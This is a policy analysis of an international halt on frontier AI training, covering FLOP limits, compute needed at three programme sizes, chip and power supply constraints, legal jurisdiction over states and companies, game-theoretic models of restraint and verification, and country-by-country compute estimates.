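# Which States Would an AI Halt Have to Bind?

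## What a halt is and what a frontier AI programme needs

A halt on frontier AI development is an agreement to stop building AI more capable than a set limit, and it binds everyone able to pass that limit. "Frontier" covers the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work that produces better ones. No such agreement is in force. People who propose a halt mostly fear that AI far more capable than humans would escape human control, and they think nobody yet knows how to prevent that.

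Capability itself is hard to limit in a treaty, because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. Drafters therefore tend to limit something they can count, usually the arithmetic operations used in training. One operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, is a FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid any run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid research into better training methods, because they produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. People could keep using existing AI systems, and developers could still make narrow ones, such as those for self-driving cars. The 10²⁴ limit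 is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that many operations to train. Some of the other proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) set the limit as high as 10²⁷.

A pause by one company stops only that company's work, and the company can start again whenever it likes. A pause by one country has much the same limits. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would need perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses of the time needed to catch up, not the time needed to build something dangerous. Still, a partial halt stops progress at the frontier only until the best-placed developer outside it catches up.

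### Who could break a halt

The simplest case is a company acting alone. Suppose the US government forbade larger training runs and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started one anyway at its data centre in Memphis. That would be a crime inside one country, whose government has police, courts and control over the electricity supply.

A state-backed programme is AI development by a company or institute that a government funds, supplies or directs. The five-gigawatt AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi is a plausible example. The Emirati company G42 and several American companies are behind it, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, classes it as a mix of public and private. In a state programme, a government body such as a ministry, an army or a national laboratory does the work itself. An example would be a defence ministry training its own models on its own chips at a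 military base. The border between the two is blurry, and a government could move a project across it in either direction.

Either kind becomes a covert programme when a state hides it from other states in breach of a halt. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that this could change as governments realised how advanced AI would affect their power. They say their proposed agreement might fail because some countries never join or because countries that do join back covert projects. States would guard against such projects by verification, which means checking that other states are keeping the agreement. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) design their checks on the assumption that the likely cheats are well-resourced states, which is a much harder standard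 to meet than catching a company.

### From chips to FLOP

Any frontier AI programme needs specialised chips, electricity to run and cool them, and researchers who know how to build a capable model. The chips are the easiest of these to count. Because AI chips differ greatly in processing power, or compute, analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak processing power of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022.

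The step from chips to training FLOP takes a little multiplication. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second when it works with 8-bit numbers, a coarse format that suits AI. That figure assumes a shortcut that skips some of the work, so for ordinary training one has to halve it, to 1,979 trillion. Now take 100,000 such chips and run them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. At full speed they would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations. No real cluster gets near full speed, since chips break down and spend time waiting for data from one another. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, put the useful total for exactly this case at about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or some 35% of the peak:

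100,000 chips × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.35 ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

For comparison, the largest training run in Epoch AI's records in mid-2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 100,000 chips would take a little under three months to train that model, which belongs to SpaceXAI. Newer models have probably used more compute, since training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

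### Three sizes of programme

From here on, this report uses 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 H100-equivalents as reference sizes. The table applies the conversion above to each, assuming the same 35% throughout, which may be too high for the largest size.

| Size level (H100-equivalents) | Power for the servers, if all are H100s | Training FLOP in 100 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
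|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 13 MW | 6 × 10²⁵ | 40 hours | 4.6 years |
| 100,000 | about 130 MW | 6 × 10²⁶ | 4 hours | 5.5 months |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,300 MW | 6 × 10²⁷ | 24 minutes | 17 days |

The last two columns greatly affect how many states a halt would have to bind. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, even the smallest programme could break the halt over a weekend. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, that programme would need years, and only the two largest sizes of programme are a pressing worry. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep at most 16 H100s outside a monitored site. At the same rate, those chips would need almost three years to reach even the lower limit.

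One H100 draws up to 700 watts, but its server also has processors, network cards and power supplies that use power. NVIDIA gives a maximum of about 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, which is 1,275 watts per chip, or about 130 megawatts (MW) for 100,000 chips. SemiAnalysis puts the total at around 150 MW once storage and the network between servers are included. Cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 50%, according to Epoch AI.

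Newer chips do more computing per watt. Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, has 946 MW of power for its computing hardware and the processing power of 1.11 million H100s, or about 850 watts per H100-equivalent. A state that can get only older chips therefore needs perhaps 50% more electricity for the same compute, which makes its demand more noticeable on the grid.

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 was also the world's largest AI data centre by compute in late November 2026. The site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle runs for OpenAI came next with 1.02 million H100-equivalents, followed by Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana (818,000), Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta (769,000) and a Google site in Pryor, Oklahoma (637,000). The top size level is thus roughly the size of the biggest American sites now. The middle level matches the largest site in September 2024,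 SpaceXAI's older Colossus 1, which had 100,000. The bottom level is far behind the frontier, but Koopmanschap and Barten reckon it is about the smallest facility that satellite images reliably reveal, which would matter to a state that meant to cheat.

These rankings are approximate. Epoch AI expects its figure for a record-holding site to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth about 80% of the time, so either of the top two could be below a million. A data centre is also not the same as a training cluster. Owners often split one site among several jobs, and they can link several sites to work as one, though nobody has yet shown such linking at frontier scale. Scher and Thiergart expect a government that broke an agreement to link sites in this way, spreading the training over sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. The size levels therefore count all the chips that a programme can use together,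 wherever they are.

A programme also needs more compute than its final training run uses. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the five leading American developers each had access to between 615,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI, at the top of that range, used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A covert programme has no customers to serve, so it could manage with much less. It could also skip some experiments by copying methods others had already worked out, but probably not all of them if it wanted to go beyond the frontier.

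### What money does not buy

A government with a large budget and nothing else would run into trouble with the chips first, because a very short list of companies makes the most advanced ones:

- Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are the leading designers. They draw up the circuits and leave the manufacturing to others.
- ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon.
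- TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to make the processors. It has about 90% of the world's production at the most advanced level, by the estimate of Epoch AI.
- SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, in the United States, make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy.

TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single unit. This step, called advanced packaging, requires its own factories.

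Supply is tighter at some of these steps than at others. In 2025 the four designers took more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output, most of which went into phones, computers and similar products. A rich newcomer could outbid a phone maker for processors, but for memory it would have to outbid Nvidia, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three memory makers as effectively sold out. Price is clearly not the only obstacle, since some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines. In October 2026 SK Hynix warned that the shortage could last through 2030, and it had already committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, as Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK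 Hynix says*.

How much this matters depends on the size of the programme. Chip companies had sold about 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. A programme using 1,000,000 would need about 5% of that total, and a buyer probably couldn't collect that many unnoticed. A programme using 10,000 would need only about 0.05%, which a state could buy as finished chips from an existing owner, even during a shortage.

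Electricity follows the same pattern. Thirteen megawatts is an ordinary industrial load, while 1,300 MW is well above the city of San Diego's average draw of about 800 MW. Building at that scale takes time even for companies barely constrained by cost. Abilene went from no working compute in June 2025 to about a million H100-equivalents in November 2026. Colossus 2 was faster, but Epoch AI estimates that it still took about ten months to grow by the same amount, from September 2025 to July 2026. Epoch's records for Meta's Hyperion site begin in December 2024, and Epoch does not expect the site to reach its planned 3.7 million H100-equivalents until the start of 2028.

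A frontier AI programme also needs skilled researchers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to frontier research. An employer can offer high salaries to hire them away from others, but that doesn't quickly increase their number. A covert programme would have to recruit from a group small enough for foreign intelligence services to watch. This is probably the least durable of the obstacles, since AI systems may come to do much of the research. Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before that happens.

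A halt also looks enforceable only because there are so few suppliers. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search the world for hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could, as a last resort, stop all production of new chips because so few plants make them. Neither measure covers the chips that states and companies already hold.

### The number to find

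A state is capable at a given size if it has the chips, electricity and researchers for a programme of that size, whether or not it has such a programme. How many states are capable at 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, and how fast is each count rising? If a halt has to bind every state that could break it, these counts show how many governments must agree to it or be denied those resources. That number will grow as more countries get chips, and also as training takes less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, training that needs 100,000 chips now would need 10,000 in a little over two years. Unless a ban on research slows the fall, more states would become able to break a halt without buying another chip.

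## The argument that states, not companies, are the ones to count

Companies run the five largest AI data centres in the world, so it may seem odd to count governments. The case for doing so is short:

1. A government can license, inspect and punish the companies on its soil.
2. No higher authority can do the same to the government.
3. A government that fears a rival has a motive to carry on in secret.
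4. So whether anyone can enforce a halt depends on the states that could break it: how many there are, and whether they can check one another.

The argument is compatible with companies doing most frontier work today, because it concerns who can make whom stop. Police can act against a company that trains a forbidden model, but only other states can act against a defence ministry that does the same. The first premise holds only if every company's chips are on some government's soil, which they are. Moving data centres into orbit would not change this legally, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves a satellite under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it.

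### Whom the existing laws bind

No country has a law that halts frontier AI development, so the closest test of the first two premises is the few laws that regulate it. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same revenue threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Neither law was written with armies and ministries in mind, since they have budgets rather than revenues.

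SB 53 also leaves "lawful activity of the federal government" out of its definition of catastrophic risk. California had little choice, because under the US Constitution a state cannot regulate the federal government's own operations unless Congress allows it. California could not forbid a training run at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for example, even though the nuclear weapons lab is in the state.

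The European Union's AI Act has a wider reach, because it regulates public authorities as well as companies. A health ministry that built its own diagnostic system would have to comply. But Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that anyone markets or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". The exclusion therefore extends to state-backed programmes, such as an arms company building a system solely for a defence ministry. According to the Act's preamble, the reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security as the sole responsibility of each member state.

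China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, have a similar effect by different means. They apply to those who offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A model that an army uses only internally is outside the scope of these rules, so they hardly need a military exemption.

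These texts support the second premise better than the first. None covers the government's own secret work, but none requires a licence to train a model either, so they don't show that a government could halt a company. The events of 2026 are better evidence that it could. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, suspended two of its newest models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. The Trump administration did this with few published rules, and two of the most valuable companies in the world complied. But officials were restricting access to finished models. A halt has to stop training, which happens out of public view, and no government appears to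 have made an unwilling developer stop training yet.

The second premise also needs qualifying, because legislatures and courts can bind a government from within. In 1993 the US Congress forbade weapons laboratories to do research that could lead to a new low-yield nuclear weapon, and in 2003 it repealed the ban. Such a law does constrain the government for as long as the legislature wants it to. But foreign governments can't rely on it much, since they have no vote on its repeal and usually can't see whether secret work has already begun. Countries without independent courts lack even this constraint.

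### What international law adds

Some of the international law that binds governments already fits a halt quite well. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules on when a state is responsible for breaching its obligations. A state is responsible for anything its own organs do, including its armies and ministries, even when an official exceeds orders. A government therefore could not escape responsibility for a covert programme by blaming a disobedient general.

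State-backed programmes are a harder case. A company's conduct counts as the state's own if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice has read that test strictly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels, but that this did not make the rebels' abuses acts of the United States, which would have required effective control of the particular operations. By the same standard, a government that merely gave a company money and chips might not be responsible for the company's forbidden training run.

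A separate duty of care fills part of this gap. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the same court held Albania responsible for mines that damaged British warships in its waters. The court did not establish who had laid them, but ruled that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. An earlier arbitration made Canada pay for the damage that fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia did to farmland in Washington State. A government that hosts a company in breach of a halt could therefore be held responsible. But the duty is only to take reasonable care, so a government that honestly tried and failed to stop the company would probably have met it.

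Treaties can hold states to a stricter standard. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their national activities in space, whether an agency or a company carries them out, so no one has to show that the state controlled the company. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to criminalize the banned activities for people on its territory. Under both treaties, companies answer to their state, which answers to the other members.

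International law lacks an enforcer. A state can breach only an obligation it has, and no treaty yet forbids frontier AI training. The International Court of Justice hears cases only against states that have accepted its jurisdiction in some form, and it has no police. After losing a case there to Nicaragua, the United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution that called for compliance. Other states can retaliate, for instance by suspending trade obligations, but each decides for itself whether to do so. The second premise would be more accurate if it said that no higher authority can *compel* a government, which is enough for the argument.

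### When two rivals would both hold back

The third premise is that each government fears the other will keep developing AI. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that if American companies slow down while China continues, the United States may give up a strategic advantage. If China restrains its developers but suspects that American ones are secretly continuing, it has every reason to cheat. This can happen even if neither government wants domination.

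Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is nevertheless the rational choice for each of the two states. Whether it is depends on what each stands to gain and lose, as a small example with invented numbers illustrates. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their programmes or continue them. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

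| | B restrains | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by restraining. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by restraining. So whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true of B. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied to both companies and countries in July 2026.

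*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that description, using a comparison with nuclear weapons. Building them can be a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that gets them first can take more from its rival than the weapons cost. But using them against a rival that can hit back leaves both sides worse off than if nobody had fired. Game theorists call this second kind of game a stag hunt. A commentary in Fortune (2026) explains that the name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers a share of the stag, provided the other helps. According to the commentary, the competition between the United States and China is a stag hunt.

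A good deal therefore depends on whether building the most capable AI is like building a bomb or like using one. Suppose that continuing carries a chance *q* that somebody loses control of the AI, and that this costs both states 10, whoever built it. Cheating while the other side restrains is then worse than mutual restraint when

4(1 − *q*) − 10*q* < 3, that is, when *q* is above 1/14, or about 7%

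Above that level, a state prefers to hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. If it expects its rival to continue, it prefers to continue too, because the rival could lose control anyway and holding back would not protect it. Mutual restraint and an all-out race are both stable, in the sense that neither state gains by changing course alone, and which one results depends on trust. With these numbers, a government that puts the risk at 10% has to be about 69% sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself, while one that puts the risk at 30% needs to be only 18% sure. Both figures assume that two programmes are no more dangerous than one, and the trust required is lower if they are more dangerous. Martin and Kelly's conclusion is therefore right for governments that take loss of control seriously and have some confidence in each other, but a government that puts the risk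 at 2% is still in the prisoner's dilemma.

For a government like that, something else has to make cheating unattractive, and the obvious candidate is getting caught. Leave the risk from AI out again, and let *d* be the chance that the rival detects the cheating early enough to respond. An undetected cheat gets 4. A detected one gets 1, because the rival starts up its own programme and the race resumes. Restraint is now the better choice when

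4(1 − *d*) + *d* < 3, that is, when *d* is above 1/3

So verification can be far from perfect. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, makes the same point without the arithmetic, arguing that cheating should be detectable enough, and its consequences bad enough, that complying is the sensible strategy. The detection and consequences needed depend mostly on how much a state would gain by cheating undetected. In the table below, a state caught cheating gets 1 if the race simply resumes and loses 5 if other states also impose heavy penalties.

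| Value of cheating undetected | Detection needed if the race resumes | Detection needed with heavy penalties too |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 11% |
| 10 | 78% | 47% |
| 30 | 93% | 77% |

A government that expects AI to bring lasting military dominance belongs in the bottom row, where deterrence requires both good inspections and severe penalties. The same expectation makes it more afraid that a rival will cheat. Detection also reduces that fear, because a state that will probably learn of a breach in time risks less by complying.

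Inspectors also have less time to find a hidden programme if it is larger or the halt's limit is lower. Suppose they have a 20% chance each year of finding a given programme. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 4.6 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, giving inspectors about a 64% chance of finding it in that time. A programme ten times the size would need 5.5 months, giving them only a 10% chance unless its size makes it easier to spot. If the halt's limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, the smaller programme would reach it in 40 hours, so inspectors would have to find the site before training starts.

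The example so far treats the two states as equals. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. In the table's terms, mutual restraint may be worth 3 to the leader and only 1.5 to the trailing state. Deterring the trailing state then takes an 83% chance of detection, compared with 33% for the leader. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the two sides are. On this view, a halt that freezes a large American lead would be harder to keep than one agreed at near parity, but the leader has the least reason to wait for parity.

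More states make all of this harder. The government in the earlier example puts the risk at 10% and has to be 69% sure that nobody else is continuing. If it is 95% sure of each other state separately, it is about 90% sure of two together, 77% sure of five and 60% sure of ten. It reaches the 69% threshold with seven such rivals but not with eight. Real governments don't reason like this, and their suspicions of different rivals are not independent. But a government's confidence that all its rivals have stopped does fall as their number grows, which is the best reason to think the number of states matters, and not just which states they are.

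Companies play much the same game with one another, but a government can change their payoffs. If it fines a cheating company enough to cut its payoff from 4 to 2, and is ready to fine it again, mutual restraint becomes stable among companies that expect the government to catch the others too. When governments play the game, only the other players can punish one that cheats.

### The companies' own proposals

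Several proposals in 2026 started from the laboratories instead. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI systems might become able to design and build their own successors, and said that the company would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said that a worthwhile pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. Anthropic acknowledged that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever carries on while others stop could take the lead.

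If the laboratories are the parties, the list is short and everyone on it understands the technology. Laboratories could also move faster than a treaty conference. Five US state legislators behind the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois reasoned this way in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). In early September, they asked the laboratories to negotiate a shared pacing framework that third parties could verify, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They added that this was no replacement for action by US states, the federal government or other countries.

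Employees of the AI labs mostly agree that the labs can't halt on their own. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. Its one request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, and it doesn't ask any company to slow down now. According to Nolan, the signatories want a neutral, government-backed check that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

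In September the company heads went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, committed it to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance.

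*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the general direction within nine hours, but none of them promised a halt. Amodei says outright that pacing does not mean stopping training or technical progress.

Each of the three steps also involves governments more than the last. Companies can take the first by themselves. The second needs government support because some of the coordination would be legally difficult, as agreements between rivals to produce less can breach competition law. The third is a matter between states. Wagman welcomes the evaluators but points out that they solve a problem inside the laboratory, not the one between strategic rivals. An evaluator at Anthropic, for example, can't tell the Chinese government what the Pentagon is doing.

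Amodei also says that companies acting by themselves can slow down only by as much as American developers lead China. If they slow down by more, he writes, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was calling a full stop or pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first. The head of a leading laboratory was therefore making the third premise's point from inside a company, by giving the behaviour of foreign states as a reason not to stop.

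There are good reasons to be wary of Anthropic's account of its own motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) adds that the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before its June statement and released new models five days after it. These reasons have less force against the point about rival states, because people who oppose a slowdown also make that point. On the day of the September endorsements, David Sacks, a former Trump official, warned that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, and he suspected the companies of seeking rules that would protect them from competitors.

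The laboratories' proposals could be a useful first stage, and might gain some time while no state programme is near the frontier. But they would cover only laboratories willing to sign, which by definition excludes covert programmes.

### Objections

Some critics think the first premise gives governments too much credit, because companies can hide what they do, win over the officials who are meant to supervise them, or leave the country. Companies have already smuggled AI chips past export controls. Political pressure against a slowdown is also strong. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the profit motive and President Trump's own resistance among the obstacles, and describes a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China. But a government that a company has won over still has the power to stop that company. Because it chooses not to, other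 states would find it hard to tell apart from a state that is breaking the halt.

Moving abroad would not take a company beyond the reach of governments either. It would need chips and electricity in the new country, which even the richest companies can't assemble quickly. It would also come under the new country's government, which a halt would have to bind as well. The objection does show that a signature is not enough. A state that signs but can't or won't police its own companies leaves a gap in the agreement, so the count has to include states that would never run a programme themselves but might host somebody else's.

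Leading companies are still subject to the states that host them, even though they are more capable than most states. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and few governments could match the compute that it and its main rivals already have. Yet Anthropic had to suspend its models when the US government required it, and a company cannot station soldiers at its data centre to keep inspectors out. The argument is weaker where the host state is small. If a company's campus supplied much of the country's income, the government might not dare to close it. Other states would then have to put pressure on the host or on its more powerful allies.

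A more serious objection is that governments depend on companies for staff, chips and models, so domestic law and individual consciences would still restrain a state programme. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic in early 2026 is a fair test of this. According to the Fudan analysis, the department wanted Anthropic to drop two restrictions on the military use of Claude, one against mass surveillance of Americans and one against fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. In February a presidential directive told federal agencies to suspend use of its technology, and the Secretary of Defense labelled the company a supply chain risk. The government lost a supplier but continued its programme. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run advanced AI on its classified networks.

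Even if every company refused to develop AI further, a government that wanted to continue could use the law to draw on them. The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts for national defence. China's National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work.

Whistleblowers are a better hope. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the race towards self-improving AI, and Amodei published his essay within days. Someone who did the same from a classified programme would risk prison. American law offers intelligence staff some protected routes, such as an inspector general or the intelligence committees of Congress, but these lead to other parts of the same government, not to the foreign states that would need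 to know. Even so, every engineer who learns of a covert programme might talk or defect, which raises *d*, the chance of detection. Whistleblowers therefore constrain states by helping other states to catch them. That improves the odds in the two-state game, but it is not a reason to leave states out of the count.

The last objection, made in the Fudan analysis, is that thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source groups already put AI beyond the reach of any global pause, unlike nuclear technology, which a limited number of states control. This is wrong at present for the largest training runs, since a start-up or a university can't quietly acquire 100,000 chips, but it may become true. If the number of chips needed for a given training run keeps falling at the rate that Scher and colleagues use, a run that takes 100,000 H100s now would take 16 in about eight years. Those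 would fill two servers, few enough to escape monitoring under their proposed agreement. Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run and modify, reduce the work further, because a private group can start from a model that somebody else has trained.

Each of those groups would still live under some government, so the first premise would still be formally true. But a halt would then have to bind nearly every country in the world, and police in those countries would be looking for something the size of a large refrigerator.

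## Chips, electricity and researchers by country

Governments do not publish counts of the AI chips in their countries, so every national total is an estimate. Analysts make these estimates by listing known clusters, examining satellite images of construction sites, working out who bought the chips, and tracking shipments through customs. All of these methods put the United States far ahead. Estimates for China differ by a factor of about two, and those for other countries are less precise.

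### Chips on a country's soil

The best-known list of clusters comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They collected public reports on about 500 machines, which they estimated had only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing power. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* charts 482 machines from Epoch's data and gives the United States 77.6% of their computing power and China 10.8%. A list based on public reports favours countries where owners disclose more about their machines. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who also used Epoch's data, treated the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because so little about Chinese computing is public.

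Satellite images can reveal unannounced data centres if they are large. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large AI data centres built or under construction in July 2026, three of them in China. All the sites together come to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's AI compute, so most chips are elsewhere. Chinese sites tend to be smaller. The data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Huawei runs on its own chips, has a capacity of roughly 78,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of that of Colossus 2.

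Another approach divides the chip designers' sales among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and capital spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google had about a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, less than any of the biggest American owners. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

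Customs records put China's share about twice as high. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Smuggling probably explains much of the difference, since Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips would be about a third of China's total. China's share also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at about 5% in H100-equivalents but 11% in gigawatts, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. Even H100-equivalents may overstate the computing power of Huawei's chips, because they are based on rated speed rather than performance in use.

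Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in capacity at 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 will grow to about 50 million by the end of 2026. If the customs shares have held, the United States has about 36 million of these, China 5 million and all other countries together 9 million. China's figure is the least certain. Its share of owned chips has been falling, so a range of 2 to 5 million is safer.

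Europe has only a small part of the 9 million. Europe 2031 forecasts that the continent will have about 2 GW of AI data centres by the end of 2026, mostly in the Nordic countries. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and at that ratio Europe would have about 1.8 million. However, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's single site in New Carlisle, Indiana. The two estimates are compatible if much of Europe's capacity is in sites that are small or not publicly reported.

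For single countries the evidence is patchy, and some of it is a year old:

- **France.** Mistral, a French AI developer, has a cluster of 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). One GB300 does about 2.5 times the work of an H100, so this is roughly 34,000 H100-equivalents.
- **Germany.** The publicly funded Jupiter supercomputer has about 24,000 chips, each comparable to an H100.
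- **India.** By late 2025 a government scheme had arranged subsidised access to about 38,000 chips that private companies own. They are scattered, and E2E Networks' cluster on Air Street's list has just 1,024.
- **South Korea.** The government contracted for about 13,000 chips in 2025. In October of that year Nvidia agreed to supply some 260,000 more to the government and Korean companies over several years.
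- **The Gulf.** In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain, a Saudi state company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. That would be nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents per company.
- **Britain.** Its largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 chips comparable to H100s. American companies run much larger amounts in the country.

Announced plans are a poor guide to how many chips are running. Of the GB200 and GB300 chips that Air Street tracks, under 5% were running and about 80% were only announced. Air Street's list is also far from complete, since it includes about 100,000 such chips in operation worldwide, which is as many as Phillips-Robins and colleagues think were running at the Abilene site alone in December 2025.

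### Whose chips they are

A chip in a country may belong to a foreign company and run under software that the company controls from abroad. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a survey by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, therefore records three things about each country: how much AI compute is on its territory, which nationality owns the data centres, and which nationality designed the chips. The survey covered the locations of nine leading cloud providers, which have about 70% of the world market, and found AI chips in just over thirty countries. Most of those countries depend on American or Chinese owners, and almost all of the hardware comes from a single chip maker, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The survey covers only public clouds, so it misses private clusters such as Colossus as well as university and military machines. It also counts locations rather than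 chips, so a site with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand.

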